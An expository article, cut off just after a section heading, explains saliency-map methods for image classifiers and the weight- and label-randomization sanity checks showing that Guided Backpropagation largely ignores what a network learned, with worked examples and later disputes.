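# Saliency-map sanity checks and the controls an interpretability method must pass

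## Saliency maps before 2018 and the reasons they were trusted

A saliency map scores each pixel of an input image by how much it matters to a neural network's output. Researchers use these maps to explain why an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories, chose one category over another. Saliency mapping is one of many interpretability methods, which produce human-readable accounts of what a trained network computes or represents. Most of the popular ways to compute a saliency map date from 2013 to 2017. Several of them later failed a test in which researchers replaced the classifier's learned numbers with random ones.

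### Networks, gradients and controls

A convolutional neural network, the standard image classifier of the period, passes an image's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, and usually applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs for a given image are called its activations. The final layer outputs one number per category, the class score, and the network predicts the category with the highest score. The designer chooses the layout of the layers, called the architecture. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them and the biases over many labeled images until the right category tends to score highest, so everything the network has learned is stored in its weights and biases.

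The gradient of a class score has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the score rises when that value rises and all the others stay fixed. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which starts with the number 1 at the class score and works backward, multiplying by the weights of each layer. At a ReLU, it keeps the number unchanged if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass and otherwise replaces it with zero. Most of the methods below modify this procedure.

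A researcher who publishes a saliency map claims that certain pixels drove a particular network's score. Often the map only has to suggest an idea, and a wrong idea does little harm. Verification is more demanding, because it uses a method's output as evidence that a model has, or lacks, a safety-relevant property. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier, studied by Ribeiro and colleagues, that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A reviewer who wanted to rule out such a fault might see a map with the animal lit up and the snow dark, and approve the classifier. That inference is sound only if the map would have lit up the snow for a network that relied on snow.

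To test an interpretability method, a reviewer needs a control, which is a comparison case that lacks the thing the method should detect. A positive result there exposes an artifact. For example, a chemist who tests river water for lead runs the same test on distilled water. For an interpretability method, the control is a null model, usually a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network still produces class scores, but it has learned nothing. If its saliency maps look like those of the trained network, their appearance is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

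### From the plain gradient to SmoothGrad

A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows how the methods differ:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

The inputs represent two pixels, and f represents a class score. At x = (2, 1) the two hidden units have activations 3 and 1, so the score is 9 − 2 = 7.

The plain gradient is the oldest of the maps. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argued for it from the case of a linear classifier, whose score for class c is $S_c(I)=w_c^T I+b_c$. There the size of each weight plainly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

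$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},\qquad M_{ij}=\max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Here M is the map and k runs over the red, green and blue values of pixel (i, j). The three authors also interpreted a large entry as marking a pixel that needs the least change to affect the score the most. They added that "one can expect" such pixels to correspond to the object's location. In the hand-worked network, the first unit contributes 3·(1, 1) and the second −2·(1, −1), so the gradient is (1, 5). The second pixel is five times as influential as the first, although it has half the value.

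Sensitivity is not the same as contribution, however. Once a feature is fully present in the image, making it a little stronger may leave the score where it is, and the gradient is then close to zero at the very pixels the score rests on. Researchers call this saturation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give it as one reason for multiplying the gradient by the input, entry by entry:

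$$x\odot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

For the hand-worked network, the map is (2·1, 1·5) = (2, 5). Its entries sum to exactly 7, the network's score, because the network has no biases. This is appealing because the map can be read as dividing the score among the pixels. The drawback is that a pixel with value zero always receives zero, whatever the network does with it.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, makes the division exact for networks with biases as well. The user picks a baseline image $\bar{x}$ that represents the absence of features, often a black picture, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

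$$(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

The entries always add up to the difference between the score at the image and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. With baseline (0, 0), the result for the hand-worked network is again (2, 5). With baseline (0, 1), it is (4, 0), because the second pixel does not change along the path. The total is then f(2, 1) − f(0, 1) = 7 − 3 = 4. Both results are correct, but each explains the change in score from a different baseline.

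Guided Backpropagation has another ancestry. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what pattern in an image had caused a given activation deep inside a network. They ran the activation backward through a reversed copy of the network, the deconvnet. Simonyan and his co-authors soon showed that this amounts to computing a gradient in every respect but one, the treatment of ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined the two treatments in a method that would also work for networks without pooling layers. Write z for the unit's input on the forward pass and R for the number arriving from above on the backward pass. The rules, and the maps they produce for the hand-worked network, are these:

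| Method | What a ReLU passes down | Map at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 | (1, 5) |
| Deconvnet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | (3, 3) |
| Guided Backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | (3, 3) |

The numbers arriving at the two hidden units are 3 and −2. Guided Backpropagation drops the −2, so only 3·(1, 1) reaches the pixels. According to the review *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), it drops negative numbers because they lower the activation the user wants to visualize. The resulting picture is cleaner, but it shows the two pixels as equally important when the network is five times as sensitive to one as to the other. It would still show (3, 3) if the coefficient were −20 and the score −11. Wang and colleagues call the inability to show negative influence a clear drawback of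 both the deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation.

GradCAM was an answer to a different complaint. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, observed that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical pictures for "cat" and for "dog" when a photograph contained both animals. They moved the gradient from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$. The method averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per feature map, then adds the maps up with those weights and keeps the positive part:

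$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Z is the number of cells in the grid. The resulting map, L, separates the cat from the dog, but it is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper. Guided GradCAM restores the detail by enlarging L to the size of the image and multiplying it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map. GradCAM therefore determines only which region stays visible, while the stripes and whiskers inside that region come from Guided Backpropagation.

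SmoothGrad, by Smilkov and colleagues (2017), is a wrapper for any of these methods. Plain gradient maps look grainy, so the user adds random noise to N copies of the image, computes a map E for each, and averages:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N E(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Suppose a tenth of the noisy copies of (2, 1) have $x_1 < x_2$, with the first unit still on. For those copies, the second unit is off and the gradient is (3, 3). The average gradient is 0.9·(1, 5) + 0.1·(3, 3) = (1.2, 4.8), which combines the network's behavior at the image and nearby.

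### How researchers judged the maps

Researchers had no ground truth against which to check saliency maps. As Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) explained in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, a ground truth would require full knowledge of how the network reaches its decision, which is what the maps were meant to supply. Researchers used substitutes instead, and the most common was how the maps looked. Selvaraju and colleagues chose Guided Backpropagation over the deconvnet as the fine-grained half of Guided GradCAM because its images had fewer artifacts and less noise. Adebayo and colleagues later wrote that visual appeal had often guided research on saliency methods.

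Researchers tested saliency maps quantitatively by using them to locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used the brightest and darkest parts of the gradient map to seed a standard segmentation program, drew a box around the result, and entered the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. Their error rate was 46.4 percent with five guesses per image. The winner, which was trained on boxes drawn by people, reached 29.9 percent, but the box-trained system that Simonyan's group at Oxford had entered the year before had an error rate of 50.0 percent. The 2013 result was impressive for a network trained without boxes. Grad-CAM did better than the plain gradient on the same kind of test. Using the same network for both methods and one guess per image, Selvaraju and colleagues measured an error of 56.5 percent for Grad-CAM and 61.1 percent for the gradient.

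Another approach was to alter the image. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across photographs and recorded the class probability at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. Activity in the feature map they had visualized also fell when the square covered the part of the image shown in the visualization, and they took this as validation of their pictures. But their photograph of a car gave reason for caution, because the strongest feature responded to lettering on the bodywork while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. Samek and colleagues and Montavon and colleagues later scored saliency methods by disturbing the pixels a map ranks highest and measuring how far the class score falls. Wang and colleagues point out that an image with pixels removed is unlike anything in the training set, so it is difficult to tell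 whether the score falls because important evidence is gone or because the damage itself disrupts the network.

Proponents also made formal arguments, proposing several properties as axioms for a good method, including completeness and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires identical maps for any two networks that give identical outputs on every input. Such axioms rule out some bad methods, but a method can satisfy them and still produce nothing useful.

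All these evaluations compare a map with the image, with a human's idea of the image, or with the behavior of the one trained network being explained. None compares it with a map from an untrained network. A procedure that ignored the network's weights and outlined the most prominent object in a photograph could therefore do well on them. Its maps would be sharp, and the boxes would sit on the object. It would also do well on the deletion test, because the trained network recognizes the object from those pixels and removing them would lower the score. A good deletion result is real evidence that the highlighted region matters to the network, but it doesn't show whether the region came from the network or from the photograph.

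The human studies of Selvaraju and colleagues came closer to a proper control. Untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by their Guided GradCAM maps, even when both networks made the same predictions, so the maps varied with the network in a way people could use. But comparing two working classifiers is a much weaker test than comparing a working classifier with a random one, and the two classifiers' maps may differ only in the coarse region GradCAM highlights, not in the detail within it.

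*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) tested how well saliency maps separate foreground objects from background in 4,276 ImageNet images. As a control, it gave the same segmentation program a fixed Gaussian blob, which contains no information about the network or the image. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true object regions. With the older AlexNet classifier as the network, the deconvnet scored 48.3 percent and the plain gradient 57.1 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for the blob. The deconvnet also labeled a smaller share of pixels correctly than the blob did. The control thus removed most of the evidence for the deconvnet, while the gradient kept a lead of about 11 points. However, a blob can only show how much a score depends on objects being near the center. It cannot detect whether a map traces the object's edges without using what the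 network has learned.

### Warnings in 2016 and 2017

In the same paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi expressed the plain gradient, the deconvnet and a hybrid with the ReLU rule of Guided Backpropagation as a single backward procedure. It uses the choice of neuron to explain and a record of the forward pass. The record shows which ReLUs were on and which positions max pooling selected, since max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood. If the picture explains the chosen neuron, it should change when the neuron changes and the record stays fixed. They tried the most active neuron, then a random one, then a random positive mixture of all neurons. The more troubling result was that the pictures barely differed, especially for the deeper layers.

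Their explanation was that the record holds the position and sign of activity in the network but not its strength. They compared it to phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Randomizing the height of each wave while keeping its position leaves the image's edges recognizable. On this account, a map "for" a class emphasizes whatever foreground object the network picked up, and the class name contributes little. This fits the identical cat and dog pictures that Selvaraju's group reported in the same year. The evidence was mostly pictures compared by eye. The paper includes a visualization computed with random filter weights, but they used it only to show that the extent of the lit-up patch depends on the architecture.

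Kindermans and colleagues changed how the image was encoded. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they built a second network for values from −1 to 0 by adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have identical weights, gradients and outputs, so the group argued that a reliable method must give identical maps for both. They called this requirement input invariance. The hand-worked network shows that gradient times input fails it. Suppose we subtract 1 from both pixels, so that (2, 1) becomes (1, 0), and add a bias of 2 to the first unit. The score is still 7 and the gradient is still (1, 5), but gradient times input changes from (2, 5) to (1, 0).

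Integrated Gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a black image as the baseline, because the black image shifts along with the data. The black baseline also failed when the group shifted every image by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant gray. The group then calculated a faint shift from a hand-drawn cat, and the cat appeared in the explanation of a digit under every attribution method they tried except PatternAttribution, which uses the covariance of the data to correct for shifts.

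One can dispute how damning this is, because after the shift from the 0-to-1 range, zero stands for white instead of black. A map with a zero baseline is therefore computed against a different reference and ought to change. The cat result is harder to excuse. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed, which mattered more for what came later. The group explained that the two networks share their weights, so methods of this kind cannot tell them apart. A method can pass this test even if its maps do not depend on the learned weights at all.

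Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, made changes to images that were too small to see, without altering the network. For each of 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, they searched for the change that would move the saliency map furthest while keeping the predicted label the same. In one case, the map's bright region moved from a truck to the cloud above it. Even with random noise of at most 8 units per pixel value, the thousand most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 percent on average. This was true for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and another method, DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients held up best against the deliberate attacks.

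The hand-worked network has the same weakness near the line where its two inputs are equal. At (1.01, 1) the gradient is (1, 5) and the score is 6.01. At (0.99, 1) the second unit has switched off, so the gradient is (3, 3) and the score is 5.97. A deep network has many such switching points, and tiny changes to many of an image's thousands of pixels can together push the input across them.

Ghorbani and colleagues did not blame the methods when the maps for two images differed wildly. They argued that the gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each image, so the maps differ because the sensitivity does. This defense is sound for the plain gradient, which is by definition a derivative of the trained network, but it does not extend to Guided Backpropagation. Of the three procedures that Mahendran and Vedaldi had compared, only the plain gradient had an immediate interpretation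 as a derivative of the network, even though the hybrid that used Guided Backpropagation's ReLU rule produced the sharpest pictures.

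## Randomization tests for saliency maps in 2018

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, computed saliency maps for trained image classifiers, replaced the classifiers' learned weights with random numbers, and computed the maps again. Earlier evaluations had not made this comparison. The team also trained classifiers on shuffled labels and examined the resulting maps. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed in both experiments. Guided Backpropagation, known for its clean pictures, still outlined the same objects after the weights were randomized.

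### The argument from invariance

A saliency method E takes an image x and a network with weights θ and returns a map E(x, θ). Suppose the map stays the same whatever other weights θ′ take the place of θ:

$$E(x,\theta)=E(x,\theta')\quad\text{for every image }x$$

Two networks of the same architecture then get the same map, even if one recognizes huskies by their faces and the other by the snow behind them, so nobody can find the fault by inspecting the map.

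Adebayo's group called a change an invariance of the method if it leaves the map unchanged. Their rule was that one can safely reject a method for any task that depends on something to which the method is invariant. Every method has some invariances, and whether one of them matters depends on the use. An engineer looking for a fault in a trained network, for example, needs a map that depends on the weights. But the group accepted that a map independent of the weights might be useful to somebody studying how an architecture treats images before training.

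The same reasoning applies to training data. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same saliency maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those maps cannot explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. The group gave this example and noted that a published procedure for finding shadows in ultrasound images already used Guided Backpropagation.

The argument can only rule methods out. A program that fed a network's weights into a random number generator and displayed the output as a map would give a new map for every new set of weights, but it would explain nothing. The group therefore described their tests as sanity checks to perform before using a method in practice. Two maps are rarely identical in every pixel, so the verdict depends on how similar they are and on the person or metric used to judge the similarity. The group set no numerical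 threshold for failure.

### Randomizing weights and labels

The weight randomization test had two forms. In cascading randomization, the group randomized the weights of the top layer, which outputs the class scores, and computed the map. They then randomized the next layer down as well and recomputed the map, continuing until no learned weights were left. They used Inception v3, a publicly available network that Google had trained on ImageNet, whose five best guesses included the right category 93.9 percent of the time. The cascade took 17 phases: the class-score layer, then eleven blocks of parallel filters, then five ordinary convolutional layers. In each phase the group redrew the filter weights, biases and batch-normalization variables, which rescale activations.

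The first phase alone should make the network's predictions no better than guesses, because a random top layer turns the class scores into random mixtures of the features the other layers detect. A map that looks the same after this phase cannot depend on how the network combines those features into a decision, although it may still depend on the features themselves.

The other form of the test randomized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others. It shows whether a map depends more on lower or higher layers. Cascading randomization cannot separate their effects, because it randomizes a lower layer only after randomizing every layer above it.

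For the label randomization test, the group shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of the training images. Zhang and colleagues had shown that large networks can memorize random labels in this way. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. It is a subtler control than a network with random weights because it has been trained and has learned a good deal about its training images, even though the labels have no real relationship to them.

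The group ran the label test on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. They used a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, which scored 99.2 and 98.7 percent respectively on MNIST when trained on the true labels. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued that the choice of tasks had confounded the method's results.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

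The group compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two of these are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which lists the pixels of each map in order of importance and compares the two orders. With n pixels, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of pixel i, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A Spearman rank correlation of 1 means that two maps rank the pixels in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a value near 0 means no relationship. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" calculates it once with the signs of the map and once with absolute values, which treat a pixel that lowers the class score like one that raises it. The choice can reverse the result. For example, the three-pixel maps (5, −4, 1) and (−5, 4, 1) have identical absolute values, so their correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the ranks are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), the squared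 differences sum to 8, and the correlation is −1.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both maps and compares brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. The fourth measure, histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records how strongly edges run in each direction within a cell, and correlates the two maps' records. The group used SSIM and HOGs only on ImageNet photographs, to avoid the somewhat artificial structure of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pictures.

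"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" calibrated its similarity measures by comparing real maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero for the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The highest value was 0.078, for the HOGs similarity of two noise images. The measures therefore do not rate images without structure as similar. But two maps may both contain a faint copy of the photograph, which would make them similar regardless of what the networks had learned, and a comparison with noise cannot detect that.

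### Which maps changed

Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues wrote that the two methods "show no change regardless of model degradation" on every architecture and data set in the cascade. The maps also stayed almost the same when only one layer was random. The appendix includes a medical example, in which an Inception v4 network had learned to estimate a child's age in months from bone X-rays. The Guided Backpropagation map of one X-ray looked virtually the same for the trained network as for one with completely random weights.

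The plain gradient passed, since its maps changed as the cascade progressed. GradCAM also passed, but the evidence was mixed. In the SSIM plot for Inception v3, its curve lay at the top with those of the two methods that failed, so it would have failed by that measure alone. This is probably because GradCAM's maps are coarse, so most of SSIM's small windows fall on smooth areas that look alike in any two maps. Guided GradCAM failed because it takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation.

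Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The rank correlation with absolute values was high, as were the SSIM and HOGs similarity scores. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed curves for Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincide, so all three methods would pass equally well if signed correlation were the only criterion. The plain gradient did better in the paper because its maps also changed visibly.

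The label test gave a similar ordering of the methods. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and GradCAM's regions became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly this time, but for a handwritten zero they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, although the network had learned only random labels. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many signs changed but the digit remained easy to see. The group thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

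The hand-worked network, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, shows how the methods can part ways. Suppose we randomize only its top weights, 3 and −2, as in the first phase of a cascade, and compute the maps at the image (2, 1) again:

| Top weights | Score | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −2 (trained) | 7 | (1, 5) | (2, 5) | (3, 3) |
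| 0.5, −4 | −2.5 | (−3.5, 4.5) | (−7, 4.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.5, 4 | 5.5 | (4.5, −3.5) | (9, −3.5) | (4.5, −3.5) |
| −0.5, −4 | −5.5 | (−4.5, 3.5) | (−9, 3.5) | (0, 0) |

With weights 0.5 and −4, the score changes sign, and so does the gradient at the first pixel. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative weight and passes on 0.5·(1, 1). Software rescales a map before displaying it, so (0.5, 0.5) and (3, 3) give the same picture. But this agreement depends on the signs of the weights. If the second weight is positive, Guided Backpropagation drops nothing and its map equals the gradient, and if both weights are negative, its map is blank. Guided Backpropagation therefore does respond to top weights in a network with two hidden units, so this example alone does not explain why it doesn't in a large network.

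### The dispute over Integrated Gradients

An earlier workshop paper by four of the six authors, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), was harsher. It concluded that random and trained networks give visually and quantitatively similar explanations, even with the plain gradient. On 200 ImageNet photographs from ten categories, the rank correlations for the gradient and for Integrated Gradients declined at first, then held steady as the middle blocks of Inception v3 were randomized.

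In June 2018, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients objected to the workshop paper's result for their method on MNIST. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the result to the use of absolute values and to black pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a value of exactly zero, for any network. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black, so two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels regardless of which networks produced them.

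One can work out how much this inflates the correlation. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other pixels have positive values with no relationship between the maps. The zeros tie for the lowest ranks, and for a large image the rank correlation is then close to

$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}$$

This gives 0.86 for p = 0.5, which agrees with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly got in a simulation, and 0.98 for p = 0.8. Two unrelated networks would thus appear to have almost the same map.

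They then repeated the cascade on 50 digits. When they counted only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped sharply after the first phase and leveled off at about 0.4. They got an average of 0.424 when they multiplied digits by random vectors and compared the absolute values, so the remaining similarity was about what the shared image produces alone. When they kept the signs and all the pixels, the correlation fell to 0.0. The total of the map also shrank toward zero, as completeness requires when the score for the original label collapses. This is not visible in a displayed map, because the software stretches every map to the same range of brightness.

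Sundararajan and Taly examined only one method on one data set, and they did not claim that saliency methods are trustworthy. They agreed that people look at pictures rather than numbers and that the display of attributions needed more work.

The October paper addressed these points. It reported rank correlations both with and without absolute values, showed signed maps in two colors, and moved the plain gradient to the methods that pass. It kept the warning about pictures. The group acknowledged that rescaling hides the total of an Integrated Gradients map but argued that this total would not affect how people perceive the image.

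The two sides agree on most of the facts by this point. The signed values of Integrated Gradients depend on the model's weights, but a picture of their absolute values barely changes when the weights become random, and most people who use saliency maps to approve a classifier look at such pictures. Black pixels cannot fully explain why the picture changes so little, because the bird remained visible in the maps for ImageNet photographs, where far fewer pixels are exactly black.

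### The input as a source of structure

Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and related methods such as DeepLIFT compute, exactly or approximately, the product of the image x and a gradient. Adebayo and colleagues tested what the image contributes by removing the network. They drew two random vectors u and v and compared x ⊙ u with x ⊙ v, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The structure of the image dominated both products, especially for images with large black areas. Each random entry changes the brightness of its pixel, but on average the bright parts of the image stay brighter than the dark parts.

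A linear model shows the same thing without a simulation. Let f(x) = w·x. The gradient is w everywhere, so it comes out of the integral in the formula for Integrated Gradients:

$$(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1 w\,d\alpha=(x-\bar{x})\odot w$$

The paper gives half this result because its integral contains an extra factor α. The entries of the correct map sum to w·(x − x̄), which equals f(x) − f(x̄), as completeness requires. This error does not affect the paper's argument, since rescaling the map removes a constant factor. If w is random, the gradient map is white noise, while the Integrated Gradients map with a black baseline is a noisy copy of the photograph. Yet the method uses every weight, and changing any weight changes the map at the corresponding pixel unless that pixel is black. A map can therefore depend fully on a network and still look like the image.

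The image can also get into the map through the ReLUs. The group analyzed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter w, whose output is the sum of its ReLU activations over the whole image:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

Here w * x is the result of sliding the filter over the image. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is on and 0 if it is off. A pixel affects the nine positions around it, so away from the border its gradient is

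$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

Brightness affects this formula only by determining which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some may be on and others off, which changes the gradient.

The effect appears even in a single row of pixels, such as (1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5), with a filter that adds each pixel to its left neighbor and subtracts its right neighbor. In the flat parts the result is 1 or 5, so the ReLUs are on. At the last dark pixel it is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, so that ReLU is off. From the second pixel to the seventh, the gradients are 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1. The dark and bright areas both get 1 and only the pixels around the edge differ, so the map marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing.

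This example explains how a random filter can behave like an edge detector, a classical image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network or training data. It does not explain why the plain gradient passed the tests and Guided Backpropagation failed, because the two methods give the same result in this network. All the weights above the ReLUs equal 1, so Guided Backpropagation has no negative numbers to drop. The group suggested only that a similar principle might hold for stacked layers.

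"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector. By structural similarity (SSIM), the closest matches were Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods that responded least to randomization. An edge detector's output can easily look like an explanation. When a classifier names the bird in an image and the edge map outlines it, a viewer who expects the two to be connected will find the map convincing. The paper described this as a risk of confirmation bias.

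### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) appeared a few months before the sanity checks and supplied the explanation they lacked. It studies a network with one layer of N random filters, a ReLU, and a random fully connected layer that produces the class scores. It proves that when N is large, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of the class chosen.

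Write $y^{(j)}$ for the j-th small patch of the image, $w^{(i)}$ for the i-th filter, and $V_{ij}$ for the top weight that connects filter i at patch j to the chosen class score. Guided Backpropagation then produces, up to rescaling,

$$\sum_j D_j^T\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij})\;w^{(i)}\;\mathbf{1}\big[w^{(i)}\cdot y^{(j)}>0\big]$$

The operator $D_j^T$ puts the result for patch j back in its place in the image. The last factor is 1 if the filter's ReLU was on for this patch and 0 otherwise. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. With many filters, the inner sum is close to N times its average, and because V and w are independent, the average splits into two parts:

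$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(V)]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The first part is a positive constant, the same for every class. In the second, the ReLU keeps only the random filters that point in roughly the same direction as the patch. These filters are spread evenly around that direction, so their sideways components cancel in the average, leaving only the direction of the patch. Each patch therefore contributes a copy of itself, and the copies add up to the picture. The copies all have the same length, however, so faint patches gain strength relative to bright ones, and the result matches the original better in local patterns than in brightness.

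For the plain gradient, the sum contains V instead of ReLU(V). V averages to zero, so the copies cancel and leave noise. The deconvnet keeps ReLU(V) but ignores which filters were on, so the filters average to zero and also leave noise. Guided Backpropagation produces an image because it keeps ReLU(V) and uses only the filters that were on. With max pooling added, the deconvnet behaves almost the same way, because pooling mostly selects positions where the filter was on.

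The argument also explains why the hand-worked network's map depends on the signs of individual weights, since its two hidden units are too few to average over. Nie and colleagues estimated that filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colors need at most about a thousand copies for an average error below 0.1. In their experiments, 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels were enough to produce a recognizable cat. A random network without local patches, in which each of 4,096 hidden units was connected to the entire photograph, produced only noise. Even 70,000 such units on a smaller version of the photograph did worse than 64 convolutional filters.

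The group extended the proof to deeper random networks and then tested a trained one, VGG-16. They computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or the deconvnet, whether VGG-16 had trained or random weights. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two stayed almost the same despite the new classification.

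### How much of the network Guided Backpropagation ignores

The 2018 wording "no change" is too broad for VGG-16. Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation recovered every fine detail of the photograph in the random network but lost much of the background in the trained one. To find which layers caused the difference, they restored trained weights from the bottom up. The map lost more background with each group of convolutional layers restored. Once all the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the map was almost the same whether the fully connected layers above them were trained or random.

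They also randomized a single layer of the trained network at different depths. Randomizing the first layer made the map blurry, randomizing a middle layer left a clean picture with much of the background, and randomizing a layer near the top of the convolutional part left a clean picture with no background. Guided Backpropagation thus depends on which patches get through the trained filters, mostly the filters in early layers. It shows almost nothing about how the upper layers turn those patches into a class.

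In 2020 Adebayo's group reran their Guided Backpropagation experiments because the original code had a bug, and reported that the conclusions were unchanged. A follow-up, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), makes the narrower claim that methods like Guided Backpropagation are invariant to higher-layer weights. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) extended the finding to most other methods with modified backpropagation rules, with DeepLIFT as the exception.

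The narrower formulation still rules out Guided Backpropagation for most of the tasks people had in mind. A classifier that learns to treat snow as evidence of a wolf may store that association in its upper layers, and a Guided Backpropagation map would look the same with or without it. The map could still help a researcher see which parts of an image survive the early filters. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation of new methods, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". But they also listed which methods pass and fail, and wrote that the failing ones cannot support tasks that require faithfulness to the model or to the process that generated the data. By their own argument from invariance, a method can only be judged unsuitable for a particular task, and passing shows only that its maps change when the weights or the labels do.

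## Disputes over the tests and the fate of the methods that failed, 2019 to 2026

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues treated a saliency map that changes little when a network's weights are randomized as evidence that the method ignores those weights. Later critics pointed out other reasons a map might change little. The image may contain only one object worth highlighting, the random network may still respond to the same regions as the trained one, or the similarity measure may favor noisy maps over clean ones. These criticisms narrowed what the tests can show, but mathematical arguments and experiments with intact networks also support the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores a network's upper layers. Other researchers asked whether the maps help people find faults in a network, and most of their results were discouraging.

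### How the task affects the verdict

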